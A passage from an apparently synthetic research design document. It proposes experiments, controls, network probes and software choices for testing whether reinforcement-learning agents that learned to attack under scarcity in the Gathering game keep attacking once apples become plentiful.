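| Fixed weights, peaceful rival | Attacks continue | Attacks continue | Attacks continue | Attacks continue |
| No rival, fixed or learning | Little firing | Little firing | Little firing | Little firing |
| Mixed group, respawn time shown, fixed weights, original partner | Attacks continue | Few attacks | Few attacks | Attacks may continue |
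| Learning, original partner | Attacks continue | Attacks stop soon | Attacks fade slowly | Attacks continue |
| Learning, peaceful rival | Attacks continue | Attacks stop soon | Attacks fade slowly | Attacks stop soon |
| Learning, original partner, harmless beam | Attacks stop soon | Attacks stop soon | Attacks fade slowly | Attacks stop soon |
| Learning, original partner, no extra apples from removal | Attacks stop soon | Attacks stop soon | Attacks fade slowly | Attacks continue |
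| Learning, original partner, worthless apples and a charge of 0.01 per shot | Attacks stop soon | Attacks stop soon | Attacks fade slowly | Attacks stop soon |
| Learning, original partner, higher price per shot | Agents pay up to the value of the extra apples | Attacks stop sooner | Attacks fade faster | Agents pay up to the value of safety |

Separating all four explanations takes two tests. The agent keeps learning in both, alongside its original partner in one and a peaceful rival in the other. Each explanation predicts a different pair of results.

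Carry-over and slow unlearning predict the same behavior whenever the weights are fixed, because both assume the agent learned a preference under scarcity. They differ only in how long that preference lasts once learning resumes. The 100-episode boundary is a convention, so the experimenter should also publish the whole curve.

The other tests help when more than one explanation is true. For example, attacks might continue beside the original partner but fade slowly beside a peaceful rival. No column of the table predicts this pattern, but it would occur if the agents were slow to unlearn and also had reason to defend themselves. If attacks continue even after millions of steps with a harmless beam, none of the four explanations is enough, and the network may have lost its ability to learn the small difference between firing and gathering.

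If attacking still gets agents more apples, the abundance group should learn to attack too. Both groups would then fire at similarly high rates, so the persistence score would be near zero. The score could be higher if only skilled shooters benefit from attacking. To check for this, another group can train in the plentiful game with a reward of 1 for each tag until its agents aim as well as the scarcity group. The experimenter then removes that reward. If these agents also keep shooting beside a peaceful rival for as long as shooting gets them more apples, their skill explains the attacks and a history of scarcity is unnecessary.

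### A return to scarcity

Agents that have stopped attacking may still differ from agents that never attacked. The experimenter can test this by making apples scarce again and counting the episodes until the agents reach half the attack rate they reached when apples were first scarce. If this took 2,000 episodes the first time and 200 the second, the agents relearned attacking ten times as fast.

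Some copies of the agents should first return to scarcity with their weights fixed. If they attack at once, they kept the tendency to attack when apples are scarce, even though they stopped attacking when apples were plentiful. Relearning cannot explain these attacks, because agents with fixed weights cannot learn.

If attacks return only with further learning, practice at aiming could explain how quickly the scarcity group resumes them. The abundance group is one comparison, because it faces scarcity for the first time and has to learn both when and how to attack. The group rewarded for tags is a better one, because it has already learned to aim. Schulz and Scheuber recommend this kind of control, which has the same history except for the feature under test. If the scarcity group and the tag-reward group take up attacking equally fast, the scarcity group's speed comes from its aim and not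 from its earlier scarcity.

### Three kinds of agent

The experiment should start with the memoryless Q-network from the original experiments, because the evidence that scarcity increases attacks comes from that network. Repeating the experiment with a recurrent actor-critic and a planning agent would then show how far the results depend on the type of agent.

An agent with a recurrent network can remember earlier steps. Even if the image doesn't show the respawn time, such an agent in the mixed group might attack at the start of a plentiful episode and stop after seeing a few quick respawns. The experimenter should therefore plot how often it fires at each step of the episode, because an average over the whole episode would hide the change.

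A planning agent should stop attacking a peaceful rival as soon as its model of the game is correct, but existing planning agents often adapt badly. Earlier work found that the planning agent MuZero adapted poorly in the original version of the two-exit test described above, from *The LoCA Regret* (2020). Wan and colleagues later found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two other agents that learn models, also adapted poorly.

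They traced some of the failures with three simple planners on a grid, all of which learned the original task equally well. After the reward changed, only the planner that kept revising its estimates for randomly chosen places found the new best route. Another revised its estimate only for the place it currently occupied, so the change in reward never affected its estimates for the rest of the grid. The third predicted two steps ahead, but it made those predictions as if it would still follow its old route. A planning agent that keeps attacking in Gathering could have either of these faults, so its attacks would not show that it had formed a habit.

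*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that the original test never changes which situations follow from an action, and proposes a harder test that does. An agent that has passed only the original test might still fail when the respawn time changes.

To avoid these difficulties, the experimenter can include a planner that uses the real game code to try out sequences of actions and pick the best. It has to look about 30 steps ahead to cover five steps of aiming and 25 of removal. With eight actions there are about 10²⁷ sequences of that length, so it must sample them rather than check them all. One version plans with the new respawn time and another with the old one. Any difference in their firing comes from the outdated respawn time alone, so that difference can serve as a standard for judging planners that learn their own models.

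### Looking inside the network

A Q-network's firing rate can stay the same while its preference for firing weakens. The experimenter can measure this preference by recording the value of firing minus the value of the best other action. The experimenter should show every network the same saved images, sorted by the number of apples in view and the rival's position. Values are about five times as large in the plentiful game as in the scarce one, so the experimenter should also report the difference as a share of the total value.

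For an actor-critic, the corresponding measure is the probability of firing divided by the probability of the best alternative action. For a planner, it is the predicted number of apples after an attack and after peaceful gathering.

A probe, a simple classifier like those used on the Sokoban networks, could test whether the recurrent agents represent how fast apples return. If the probe succeeds but the agent fires as often as before, the agent has the information but does not use it to decide whether to attack. If the probe fails, the agent may lack the information it would need to change its behavior, although a better probe might still find it.

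Interventions give better evidence of what a network uses. The Q-network has only 64 hidden units, so the experimenter can silence them one at a time and see which silenced units make the agent fire less often. Schulz and Scheuber warn that such changes may simply damage a network, and recommend checking unrelated abilities. In Gathering, an agent with a silenced unit should still collect as many apples as before when it plays alone.

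The experimenter can also edit the policy. Zhang and Zhao replaced their cooperators' learned tables with a short movement rule. Agents clustered about as strongly under the rule as under the tables, with an index of 27.3 compared with 24.6. Zhang and Zhao then changed the rule so that agents were equally likely to move towards a richer patch or away from it. Clustering fell to the level of random movement in all 50 test runs, so the preference for richer patches was necessary for clustering.

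A similar rule for Gathering would list the probability of firing for each number of apples in view and each position of the rival. The experimenter could replace the entries for scenes with few apples with those from an agent trained in abundance, and leave the rest unchanged. If most attacks in a plentiful world disappeared, the agent had been responding to bare patches there as it had learned to respond to lasting scarcity.

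### Controls

The game should record whether each shot was a random action or one the network selected. It should count shots only while both agents are in play, except in the tests without a rival.

Plentiful apples may change where agents stand, and therefore how often they have a chance to shoot. Suppose an agent fires on half of the steps on which its rival is in the line of fire. If the rival is there on 20 per cent of steps under scarcity and 8 per cent in abundance, the agent's firing rate falls from 0.10 to 0.04 shots per step, although it responds to its rival exactly as before. The experimenter should therefore report shots per opportunity and the share of shots that hit, alongside the usual firing rate.

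Any large change might disrupt a trained agent, whether or not it affects the motive to attack. One control keeps apples scarce but makes each worth five times as much, and adds one worthless yellow square to the screen for every extra apple the plentiful game would have. In the earlier example, this raises a peaceful agent's reward from 0.1 to 0.5 per step, the same as in the plentiful game, and changes the image about as much as adding the apples would. But the agent still has a motive to attack, because the gain from attacking rises from 1.6 to about 8. If agents fire much less after this change, disruption could also explain part of the fall in firing when apples become plentiful.

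The unit of analysis has to be the training run rather than the episode. A thousand test episodes from one trained pair measure that pair's behavior precisely but provide little evidence about what another pair would learn. The two agents in a pair are also not independent, because each learned from the other's behavior. Zhang and Zhao averaged all the tests from each training run before comparing conditions. They then estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing ten runs at random from their ten, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. The same method works for the persistence score if each draw includes runs from every group in the formula.

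A small experiment could miss a real effect, so a score close to zero is not enough to show that aggression does not persist. The experimenter should choose a margin in advance, such as 0.1, and claim no persistence only if the whole 95 per cent interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the scarcity and abundance-only rates are known exactly, and the score averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. The interval is then about −0.06 to 0.12 with 20 runs, which is too wide, and about −0.03 to 0.09 with 40 runs, which is narrow enough.

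### Software

No current package seems to offer the whole design, but several provide parts of it. Gallego's public Python code is a good starting point for the game because it includes both Gathering and the scripted peaceful collector. But its agents receive the full game state, and the only one that learns uses a table, so the experimenter would have to add the partial colour image and the neural networks.

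Researchers could use either of two older options to check that a new version follows the same rules. HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent* has the original maps, and *deepmind MAS enviroment*, a repository linked to the 2018 paper by Wang, Hao and colleagues, also includes Gathering.

Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* has more than 50 games and more than 256 test scenarios, with example scripts for training agents. But MOSAIC's *Melting Pot* page, a third-party list, does not include Gathering among the games. Adding it would require some knowledge of Python and Lua, according to *Sorrel* (Gelpí, Ju and colleagues, 2025). Melting Pot's game engine, *dmlab2d*, is also prebuilt only for a few recent versions of Python. Melting Pot would be more useful for a follow-up study in its territory games, where agents already fight with beams.

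Gelpí and colleagues designed Sorrel, a framework for social scientists who want to build new games. It keeps an agent's observations, model and actions separate, so an experimenter could add a strip for the respawn time or replace a Q-network with a recurrent one without rewriting the game. Sorrel includes a value-based learner but only two games, Treasure Hunt and Cleanup, so the experimenter would have to build Gathering.

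The choice of software may depend on speed. With 20 runs of each group, with and without the strip, the first stage of training takes 6.4 billion steps. That would take about a week at 10,000 steps per second, or about a year at a fiftieth of that speed. *SocialJax* reports training at least 50 times as fast as Melting Pot's standard scripts, on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics card. It runs both the games and the learning on the graphics card, using a numerical library called JAX. Gathering is not one of its nine games, and its agents see an 11-by-11 grid of numbers instead of the original image. But its Commons Harvest games already have apples and a beam, so they could supply much of the code.

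It would be sensible to develop the tests in Gallego's code before rewriting the game in JAX for the full experiment. Before any switch to abundance, agents in the new version should reproduce the original result that scarcity and long removals together increase firing. If they don't, they haven't learned the aggression whose persistence the experiment is meant to measure.
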